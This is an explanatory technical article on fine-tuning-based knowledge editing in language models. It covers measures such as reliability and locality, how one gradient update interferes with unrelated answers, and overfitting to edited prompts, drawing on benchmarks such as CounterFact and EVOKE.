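# Fine-Tuning a Language Model to Change Facts Without Disturbing the Rest of Its Knowledge

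## Editing a fact and leaving the rest unchanged

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing what a trained language model answers about a particular fact while leaving its other answers alone. A model may need editing because the world has changed since its training text was collected, or because some of that text was wrong. Retraining from scratch for every correction is too expensive, so the obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further on the corrected fact. Fine-tuning can usually teach the fact, but it also tends to change answers that nobody meant to change.

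A language model can be treated as a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example input "The Space Needle is located in the city of", for which the model's top candidate is "Seattle". To produce a longer answer, the model adds one token and runs again on the extended text.

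Fine-tuning needs a number that tells how far the model is from the wanted answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. For a prompt $x$, a target answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ and weights $\theta$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

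The loss is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1, and about 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats. Global fine-tuning can change every weight, while partial fine-tuning freezes most of the model and trains only chosen layers or matrices. In both cases, the loss measures only the model's answer to the question being corrected.

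### One changed office-holder

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, imagine a model trained in 2019 that still tends to answer "Theresa May" when asked who the prime minister of the UK is. The developer wants "Boris Johnson". This request, a prompt paired with a new target answer, is called an edit, and the model before the edit is the pre-edit model. Researchers often write an edit as a subject, a relation and an object, with the object replaced: (United Kingdom, prime minister, Theresa May → Boris Johnson). Office-holders are the field's standard example, and they show how quickly a correction can become outdated. A survey by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, changes the US president from Trump to Biden, while *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) changes it from Biden to Trump.

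The edit scope is the set of inputs whose answers ought to change. If an edit updates the UK's prime minister, the scope includes "Who is the UK PM?" but not "Who is the prime minister of India?" It also excludes "Who was the UK's prime minister in 2018?", although that question shares nearly all its words with the edited one. The boundary is harder to draw for consequences of the new fact. The prime minister's constituency should change from Maidenhead to Uxbridge, even though the edit contains nothing about constituencies. Wang and colleagues score such inferences separately and call this measure portability.

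Four measures recur throughout the literature.

| Measure | What it records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt | "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" now yields Boris Johnson |
| Generalisation | How often it gives the new answer to rephrasings | "Who is the UK PM?" yields Boris Johnson too |
| Locality | How far answers outside the edit scope match those of the pre-edit model | "What team does Messi play for?" yields whatever it yielded before |
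| Capability | Scores on general benchmarks | The model solves arithmetic word problems as well as before |

Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) define the first three as averages of a yes-or-no test in *Editing the Mind of Giants*. If $f_\theta$ is the pre-edit model and $f_{\theta^*}$ the edited one, reliability is the average of $\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta^*}(x_e) = y_e\}$ over the edits, where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. Generalisation is the same average over rephrasings. Locality is the average of $\mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta^*}(x) = f_\theta(x)\}$ over inputs outside the scope. Mitchell and colleagues use a finer measure of locality, the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which is zero only when the probabilities are identical.

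Locality is judged by whether the edited model keeps the original model's answers to questions outside the edit's scope, even when those answers were wrong. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a small question-answering model was edited to say that the president of Mexico was Andrés Manuel López Obrador. When asked for the country's vice president, the edited model also named López Obrador. The original answer, "Yadier Benjamin Ramos", was wrong too, since Mexico has no vice president, but the change still counts against locality because the edit should not have affected that answer.

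*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by averaging a model's accuracy over five benchmarks: MMLU (broad knowledge), Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine), SST2 (the sentiment of film reviews), WMT16 (translation) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averages 57.26. The benchmarks are needed alongside locality because short factual questions would not reveal that a model had lost its arithmetic.

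No measure is very informative on its own. An unedited model has perfect locality, and a model that answers "Boris Johnson" to every question has perfect reliability and generalisation on this edit.

### The ideal problem

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, put the aim in a phrase: "to modify a fact without affecting the rest of the knowledge". Wang and colleagues turn it into a constrained optimisation problem. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of edits, $\mathcal{X}_e$ the scope of an edit $e$, $\mathcal{Y}^*_e$ its acceptable new answers, $\mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}$ all the scopes together, and $\mathcal{X}$ every possible input. The task is then

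$$\min_{\theta^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_e,\, y^* \in \mathcal{Y}^*_e} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x), y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\theta^*}(x) = f_\theta(x) \;\; \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}_{\mathcal{E}}.$$

The objective to minimise is the average loss on the edits over every phrasing in scope, which covers both reliability and generalisation. The constraint is the strictest form of locality, which requires the edited model to give exactly the same output as the original model on every input outside the scope.

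No one can solve this problem as stated, because the protected inputs are, for practical purposes, unlimited. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts alone. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to check. Wang and colleagues concede that even measuring locality over the whole input space is impractical.

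No one has a list of what the model knows and should keep. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that researchers hardly have access to the full extent of a model's knowledge, so they follow the common practice of using about 100,000 subject–relation–object facts drawn at random from Wikipedia to represent it. Good performance on that sample is evidence that the model has kept similar facts, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on kinds of questions missing from the sample.

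The scope of the edit is also missing. A developer supplies one prompt and one answer, and someone has to decide which other inputs should get new answers. Wang and colleagues define the scope $\mathcal{X}_e$ as the inputs that express the edited subject and relation. Read literally, this definition excludes the constituency question, so the constraint would keep its answer as Maidenhead. The scope therefore has to include the edit's consequences, which nobody can list in full either.

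Keeping the outputs on protected inputs exactly the same is also difficult. If "output" means the full set of next-token probabilities, almost any useful change to the weights will slightly shift some of them on at least one of those inputs. Requiring only the top answer to stay the same is more reasonable, though the probabilities can still change.

In practice, researchers solve a substitute problem. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a general form that adds a second loss to the loss on the edits. The second loss is computed on a sample of other queries, with the pre-edit model's outputs as the targets, and a chosen multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much preservation counts against the edit. They point out that minimising even this by ordinary gradient descent takes a lot of computation, because the sample must be very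 large to cover a wide range of knowledge. Other substitutes do without the sampled queries, and the earliest in Wang and colleagues' account limits how far the weights may move.

### Where fine-tuning stands among the methods

Wang and colleagues sort editing methods into three families, according to where the new knowledge goes and how it gets there.

External memorisation leaves the original weights unchanged and keeps edits in a store of text or in added parameters. One such system, SERAC, holds edits in a cache and uses a classifier to determine whether a question falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a separate model answers using the stored edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. Unrelated knowledge is safe as long as the classifier classifies questions correctly, but the store grows with the number of edits.

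Global optimisation methods update the model's own weights through training and try to limit the effect on other knowledge. They include constrained fine-tuning and methods that train an auxiliary network to compute the weight change, such as De Cao and colleagues' KnowledgeEditor and Mitchell and colleagues' MEND.

Local modification means looking for the weights that hold the fact and changing only those. The best-known methods work on the MLPs, the small feed-forward networks inside each layer of a transformer (the standard design of language models), and treat an MLP matrix as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, makes a small algebraic change to one such matrix so that the key for the subject retrieves a value that yields the new answer. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads many edits over several layers. *A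 Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT fits the new facts by least squares, whereas ROME imposes them exactly. AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues, projects the weight change onto directions that have no effect on the keys of sampled facts chosen for preservation.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues criticise global fine-tuning on three grounds. Its locality is weak because it changes every weight, which makes it hard to keep unedited answers as they were. It also overfits to the training example, which they think typically makes plain fine-tuning a poor editing method. Finally, it scales badly to many edits because each round of training on a large model takes a long time. However, they note that training the whole model can carry the new fact over to related inputs and so improve generalisation.

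These are a survey's judgements on other people's experiments, and the survey groups methods more loosely than its category names suggest. For example, it lists MEND under global optimisation, although Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to change only the MLPs in the last few blocks of each model. How far the criticisms hold depends on what the experiments trained and what they tested.

### The two standard test sets

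Most of those experiments use ZsRE or CounterFact. ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began in 2017 as a question-answering set. De Cao and colleagues first adopted it for editing, and Mitchell and colleagues extended it. Each record contains a question, a rephrasing, the target answer and an unrelated question for checking locality. One record, which Meng and colleagues reproduce, is about a Swiss tank. Its question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and its target answer is 1958. The rephrasing, "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", is clumsy, as automatic rewording often is. Mitchell and colleagues produced their rephrasings by translating questions into another language and back. The locality question asks when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended.

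That distance is a weakness, because an edit is most likely to alter other facts that resemble the edited one. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly to test this. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a change to a false answer. These answers were chosen to have a low probability before the edit, so that a success cannot come from knowledge the model already had. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and a rephrasing reads "Gazi University is headquartered in". The record also has ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society and the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the answer should remain Ankara. Further prompts have the model write freely, for example about the restaurants around the university, to test whether the new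 location appears without a direct question.

CounterFact's original scoring is lenient. An edit succeeds if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", even if it would generate something else, and a neighbour passes if "Ankara" remains more probable. Liu and colleagues, among others, dispute such measures. But the rephrased prompts can be harder than they look, and Yang and colleagues attribute some low generalisation scores on CounterFact to irrelevant text placed before them.

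### What "fine-tuning" usually refers to

In results tables, "fine-tuning" seldom means updating all of a model's weights. Meng and colleagues' version trains a single MLP matrix in one layer, which in GPT-2 XL is about 10 million of 1.5 billion weights. They acknowledge that this restriction gives fine-tuning an advantage over training without any guidance about where to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues restricted every method they compared, including fine-tuning, to the same few MLPs near the end of the model. Yang and colleagues re-examined two older fine-tuning methods, FT-L and FT-M, which also train only parameters picked out by research on local modification. Their own improved version trains one matrix or one layer.

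Yang and colleagues tried training all the weights but dropped the option because it edited poorly and disrupted general capabilities. This supports the survey's complaints, especially since the researchers had set out to rehabilitate fine-tuning, but they mention it only in passing and give no figures. There is therefore less direct evidence on fine-tuning all the weights than the number of published "fine-tuning" scores suggests, and a score from training one matrix cannot simply replace it.

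## How one update changes answers to unrelated questions

A language model answers every question with the same weights. No weight stores only the name of the UK's prime minister, so changing weights to correct that answer also shifts other answers that depend on them. How much another answer shifts depends on how similarly the network processes the two questions, and a short formula gives the amount when the update is small enough.

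### Interference in a linear memory

The simplest case is a single matrix $W$ used as a memory, which is how ROME and MEMIT treat an MLP matrix. A key $k$ is a vector that stands for a subject, and $Wk = v$ is the value that the memory returns for it. Suppose the value at $k$ should become $v^*$. Many changes to $W$ would achieve this, and the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes to its entries, is

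$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k$ gives exactly the missing amount, $v^* - Wk$. Gradient descent on the squared error at $k$ ends at the same matrix, because each of its steps is also some vector times $k^\top$. At any other key $k'$, the output changes by

$$\Delta W\,k' = \frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}\,(v^* - Wk).$$

If the keys have length 1, the fraction of the change that carries over from one to the other is the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3, 30% of the change carries over, and with keys at right angles, none does.

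One CounterFact edit moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. If the value consists of two scores, one for each city, the edit should change the university's scores from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a change of (−2, +2). The Turkish Historical Society also starts at (2, 0). With a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the university, it moves to (1.4, 0.6). Ankara still scores higher, so a test of the top answer detects no damage, but Ankara's lead has shrunk from 2 to 0.8, and later edits can eliminate the rest. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, the society moves to (0.8, 1.2), and the model now places it in Glasgow.

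If keys were random, an edit would rarely disturb unrelated facts. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is below 0.01 for the 14,336 dimensions of an MLP key in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. But a network builds its keys from words and their context, so similar subjects get similar keys. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares edits by how close their keys are to those of facts that should stay the same. Across five editing methods, unwanted changes were more frequent when the keys were closer. This is a correlation, because the study used existing neighbouring facts and did not deliberately vary how close their keys were.

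In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts whose subjects had either plausible names or random identifiers. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect. With name-like subjects, forgetting grew sharply as the number of new facts rose, while random identifiers caused almost no forgetting even at a million facts. This is good evidence that forgetting comes from overlap between new facts and what the model already knows, rather than from a lack of room. That is a problem for editing, because the subject of an edit nearly always has a real name similar to many others the model knows.

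### The formula for a whole network

Although a transformer is nonlinear in its weights, its output changes almost linearly when the weights change very slightly. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses this to analyse how training a model on one example affects its output on another, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the derivation.

Let $z(x)$ be the model's logits for input $x$, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities $p(x)$. Let $J(x)$ hold the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight. One step of plain gradient descent on the prompt $x$ with target token $y$, at learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by

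$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,J(x)^\top\,(p(x) - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere. The bracket is the error at $x$. At another input $x'$, the logits change by about $J(x')\,\Delta\theta$, so

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,(p(x) - e_y), \qquad K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^\top.$$

The neglected terms are of order $\eta^2$. The kernel $K$ is the matrix of inner products between the gradients at $x'$ and those at $x$. It plays the same role as $k^\top k'$ in the linear memory.

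Suppose that, when asked for the prime minister, the model gives "Theresa" a probability of 0.9 and the new answer, "Boris", 0.01. The error is +0.9 for "Theresa" and −0.99 for "Boris", so the update lowers the first logit and raises the second. The same update also shifts the logits for every other question whose gradients overlap with this question's. The updates shrink as the model learns the new answer, but under cross-entropy they never quite reach zero, so training has no natural stopping point.

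Ren shows this effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect on an image of a 0. For language models, *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports correlations of up to 0.85 between the cosine similarity of two facts' gradients and how far an edit to one fact spreads to the other. The paper's account predicts that an edit will spread between logically unrelated facts if the model stores them in similar weights.

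The kernel's size predicts damage less reliably on whole benchmarks. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles. Training data with bare answers had a much larger kernel with the model's earlier tasks than data with written reasoning. After training on bare answers, the score on RefCOCO, a test of locating objects in pictures, fell from 88.8 to 6.1. After training on reasoning written by GPT-4o, it fell only to 74.2, despite about twenty times as many steps. But on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the score fell from 86.9 to 85.9 after training on bare answers and to 69.4 after training on the reasoning.

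### Every layer adds a route

An inner product of gradients is a sum over weights, so the kernel splits into one term per layer:

$$K(x',x) = \sum_{\ell} J_\ell(x')\,J_\ell(x)^\top.$$

For a single matrix processing a single token, each entry of its term is a product of two overlaps, $(h^\top h')(g^\top g')$. Here $h$ and $h'$ are the matrix's input vectors for the two questions, and $g$ and $g'$ measure how its output affects the chosen logits. The first factor, $h^\top h'$, is the key overlap of the linear memory. Two questions therefore interfere through a matrix when they give it similar inputs and its output affects their answers in similar ways.

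Freezing a layer removes its term from the sum. Global fine-tuning keeps every term, including those for attention, MLPs and embeddings, so an edit can change an unrelated answer through any of the model's trainable matrices. Because the terms can be positive or negative and may partly cancel, training an extra layer does not always increase the total.

### How far Adam moves the weights

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually fine-tuned with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. On the first step the result is close to +1 or −1 for almost every weight, whether its gradient was large or tiny. Each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive the matching kernel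 for early training. For a single output $f$ it is

$$K_{\text{Adam}}(x',x) = \nabla f(x')^\top\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big).$$

Plain gradient descent hardly moves a weight that has little bearing on the edit, but Adam moves it as far as the most relevant weight. If the answer to an unrelated question depends on that weight, the full change affects that answer.

The total distance moved in one step is about $\eta\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ trainable weights. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one step over 8 billion weights covers

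$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.9,$$

and one step over a single MLP matrix of 59 million weights covers about 0.08. If later steps keep pushing in the same directions, both distances grow in proportion to the number of steps.

### Whether more weights must mean more damage

The comparison of 0.9 with 0.08 assumes the same learning rate and the same number of steps. Both assumptions may be unfair to global fine-tuning, which should need less training because every extra weight also helps to fit the edit. If all weights had gradients of equal size, training 136 times as many weights would allow a learning rate 136 times lower. The distance would then be about 0.007, less than a tenth of the 0.08 for the single matrix. Real gradients are far from equal, so there will still be a reduction, but a smaller one. Distance is also an imperfect guide to harm, which depends on the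 curvature in the direction of movement.

The kernel makes the argument more precise. Take plain gradient descent and a single output $f$, such as the gap between the logits of the new and old answers. Raising $f$ by some amount at the edited question $x$ changes it at $x'$ by a fraction

$$\frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)} = \frac{\sum_\ell K_\ell(x',x)}{\sum_\ell K_\ell(x,x)}$$

of that amount. Extra layers add to the top and the bottom alike, so the fraction for the whole network is a weighted average of the fractions for its layers. Suppose one layer has 0.1 on top and 1 below, and another has 0.9 on top and 3 below. Trained alone, they pass on 10% and 30% of the change. Trained together, they pass on 1.0/4, or 25%. Training everything is worse than training the best layer and better than training the worst, so the case for partial fine-tuning depends on being able to find a good layer.

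Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They then tested it on other questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on old facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLPs only, in every layer | 94.1% | 78.2% |
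| Attention only, in every layer | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the training set | not applicable | 95.8% |

Freezing attention removed many terms from the kernel but protected almost none of the old facts. Freezing the MLPs protected old facts, but only because the model learned hardly any new ones. The last row shows that training all the weights does little harm when there is nothing new to learn. None of these runs trained just one layer, so they don't show whether training a well-chosen layer would work better.

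### When the first-order picture fails

According to Malladi and colleagues, the kernel can describe a whole training run only if the model's outputs respond almost linearly to each step and the gradients stay close to what they were before training. They tested the approach on 14 language tasks, most of which involved choosing among a few labels, and found that it often worked when the task was written as a fill-in-the-blank prompt. Training a model to forget a fact can move it much further from its starting point than training on these tasks does.

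In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested whether a first-order model could predict forgetting in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For each of 64 protected facts, they tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival. When the weight changes were small, the first-order model's predicted changes in margin correlated with the actual changes at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. In the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the first-order model.

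Responses stayed proportional to the size of the nudge throughout the 40-step runs under plain gradient descent, but only for about ten steps under Adam. The first-order approach still had some use over a full run. A bound on the chance of forgetting that allowed for changes in the responses held in all 112 conditions tested, though it covered only facts whose margins were large compared with those changes.

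The kernel can also change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predict that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or reverse sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and they confirm such shifts in a toy model.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a transformer trained on two separate sets of synthetic facts and then fine-tuned on new facts that overlapped with only one of them. Recall of the other set collapsed, recovered while training continued on the same new facts, and later declined slowly. The overlapping set stayed mostly intact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that interference simply grows with overlap. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored the lost recall, so a fact that a model can no longer produce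 may still be in its weights.

### Answers that leak between questions

Ren and Sutherland tracked how the probabilities of many possible replies changed during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts and preferred replies from collections of chatbot conversations. For 500 of the prompts, they measured the probabilities of the trained reply, rephrased and scrambled versions of it, and replies to other prompts in the training set.

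The probability of the trained reply rose throughout training. The probability of rephrasings rose at first and then fell, because training on the similar reply raised it less over time while all probabilities still had to sum to one. Scrambled replies became less likely from the start. Replies to other training prompts became more likely until the end, though more slowly than the trained reply. Ren attributes this increase to training on both the prompt's own reply and the other reply with its proper prompt, each of which raised the other reply's probability.

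The researchers suggest that this may explain a kind of hallucination in which a model answers one question with facts from the answer to another. The evidence is indirect, because a reply can become much more probable and still be too unlikely ever to appear. Someone correcting several facts at once could check for such errors by testing whether the model gives any of the new answers to the other edited questions.

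Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, also observed leaks in generated text. Their dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts range from plain facts to scrambled nonsense. In each run, they trained a model on a normal task but replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the same Outlandish text for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They used Adam with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

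After a PaLM 2 model was trained on a text claiming that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion, it also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming. They measure it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme. The effect was much weaker, though still present, on prompts about other themes.

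The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

The error term in the kernel formula cannot explain this alone. The error is 0.999 for a keyword with a probability of $10^{-3}$ and 0.99999 for one with a probability of $10^{-5}$, so it contributes almost equally to the first update in both cases. The less likely keyword's probability does have to rise further before the model has learned it. Sun and colleagues found that priming rose in step with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they do not yet know the mechanism.

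One possible explanation comes from *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024), which argues that training on poorly stored facts teaches a model to attend to the type of question and ignore its subject. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a one-layer transformer. A model that did this would give the newly learned colour whenever a prompt asks for a colour, much as Sun and colleagues saw. In experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, Ghosal and colleagues found that training on the less well-known half of a question set gave accuracy 4 to 7% lower than training on the better-known half.

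Sun and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, which they call stepping stones, rewrites the text so that related words come before the surprising one. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a claim that they are a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. It also worked better than plain rewording or adding the claim's consequences. The result supports the idea that surprise helps cause priming, although the rewriting changes more about a text than the probability of one word.

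The second remedy undoes the largest 8% of weight changes at the end of training and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and prediction of Wikipedia text did not get worse. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes had preserved both the memorised text and the priming, so the largest changes seem to cause most of the priming but are not needed to retain the text. Sun and colleagues found this by accident and have no explanation for it.

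## Overfitting to the edited sentence

An edit has a single training example. Ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands of texts, so if one step helps with one text but makes the model worse on others, later steps tend to reverse the damage. Editing repeats the same prompt and answer at every step, often for dozens of steps, and the training data contains no examples that would correct damage to other answers. Yang and colleagues attribute part of fine-tuning's poor results in editing to training each edit to convergence before starting the next.

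Suppose an edit changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. A model that answers "Steve Jobs" to every question containing the word "Microsoft" fits this example, and so does a model that gives the same answer to every question about founders. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an identifiability problem. The edit specifies the answer to only one prompt, so infinitely many models can fit it and still answer other prompts differently. The model that training produces depends on the starting weights, the choice of layers, the learning rate and other settings unrelated to the fact.

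### Cross-entropy has no stopping point

Even after the new answer is likely, further training keeps increasing its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which measure how far the model favours it over all the alternatives together. This training looks harmless because the loss shrinks quickly at that point.

| Probability of the new answer | Cross-entropy | Log-odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.2 |
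| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The model's top answer is the same in all three rows. From the first row to the last, the loss falls by only about 0.1, while the log-odds more than triple. The gradient with respect to the answer's logit is $-(1-p)$, so its size falls tenfold from each row to the next. Under plain gradient descent, each further gain of 2.3 in the log-odds therefore takes about ten times as many steps as the last. Adam reduces this slowdown because the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient.

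The extra confidence can change the model's answers about other facts. In the Gazi University example, the edit turned a lead of 2 for Ankara into a lead of 2 for Glasgow, while the Turkish Historical Society, with a key overlap of 0.3, stayed in Ankara. If these cities are the only possible answers, the log-odds equal the gap between their scores, so the university's answer is already correct, with a probability of 0.88 for Glasgow. Training until that probability reaches 0.999 moves the university's log-odds by 8.9 in total, and 30% of that, or 2.7, reaches the society. This turns the society's original lead of 2 for Ankara into a lead of 0.7 for Glasgow.

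### Too narrow and too broad

Overfitting can make an edit fail in two ways. The model may not give the new answer when the question is rephrased, or it may give that answer to other questions where it is wrong. Testing with rephrased questions detects only the first failure.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, trained LoRA matrices on single edits to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. As training continued, the loss on rephrased questions kept falling. The loss on questions that required reasoning from the new fact fell at first, then rose well above its value before the edit.

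Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark, EVOKE, to find out where an edited model wrongly gives the new answer. Its 1,489 edits, taken from CounterFact and related collections, each teach the model a false answer. One changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
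|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia |
| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician |
| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from | London |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which food is Spike Hughes's home city known for? | Cheesesteaks |
| Prefix distraction | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London |

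The first two tasks test recall, and the score is the share of prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the old one. In the other four, "Philadelphia" is always wrong. The main measure for these four is the Editing Overfit Score, the share of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit's target. Despite the name, a higher score means less overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also record the average probability of the edit's target, which they call the direct probability.

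They tested plain fine-tuning, FT-L (fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change), MEND, ROME and MEMIT. They don't say which weights they trained in plain fine-tuning. But they took their settings for GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J from Meng and colleagues, whose fine-tuning baseline trains one MLP matrix, so the fine-tuning results probably come from training only part of each model.

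Fine-tuning GPT-J raised the direct probability from 0.27% to 42.5% on multi-hop questions, and from 0.31% to 56.5% on questions about the same relation but a different subject. The next table gives the scores for Llama 2, including two rows for Learn the Inference, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Paraphrase | Subject | Relation | Multi-hop | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
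| Unedited | 15.1 | 97.4 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5 | 46.1 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 5.6 |
| FT-L | 21.5 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 85.2 | 53.2 |
| ROME | 93.6 | 45.6 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 46.7 |
| ROME with Learn the Inference | 89.4 | 57.4 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.8 | 23.4 | 78.1 | 48.2 | 25.4 |
| MEMIT with Learn the Inference | 91.7 | 47.6 | 80.3 | 67.5 | 36.8 |

Fine-tuning made the new answer leak to other questions about Spike Hughes and to questions about other people's birthplaces. With ROME and MEMIT, it leaked mainly to other questions about the same subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because these two methods attach the new answer to the model's representation of the subject, whereas fine-tuning attaches it to the whole prompt.

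FT-L had the opposite problem. It succeeded on 92.7% of the exact edit prompts but on only 21.5% of rephrasings, barely above the unedited model, so its low leakage is weak evidence that it edits well. MEND had both problems on GPT-J. It succeeded on only 54.2% of rephrasings, and its relation score still fell from 84.3 to 53.1.

The leak can be severe. After editing GPT-J to place the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun in Portugal, the researchers asked it for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located. The fine-tuned model wrote "Portugal" over and over. The ROME and MEMIT versions also answered "Portugal", but adding Learn the Inference changed both answers to "Lisbon".

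### Common remedies and Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues tried four standard remedies. Loosening FT-L's cap on weight movement improved performance on rephrasings but also increased leakage, which was severe by the time that performance was satisfactory. Editing many facts in one batch made little difference, probably because the model still trained on only one sentence per fact. Spreading the update over more layers reduced leakage but slightly worsened performance on rephrasings.

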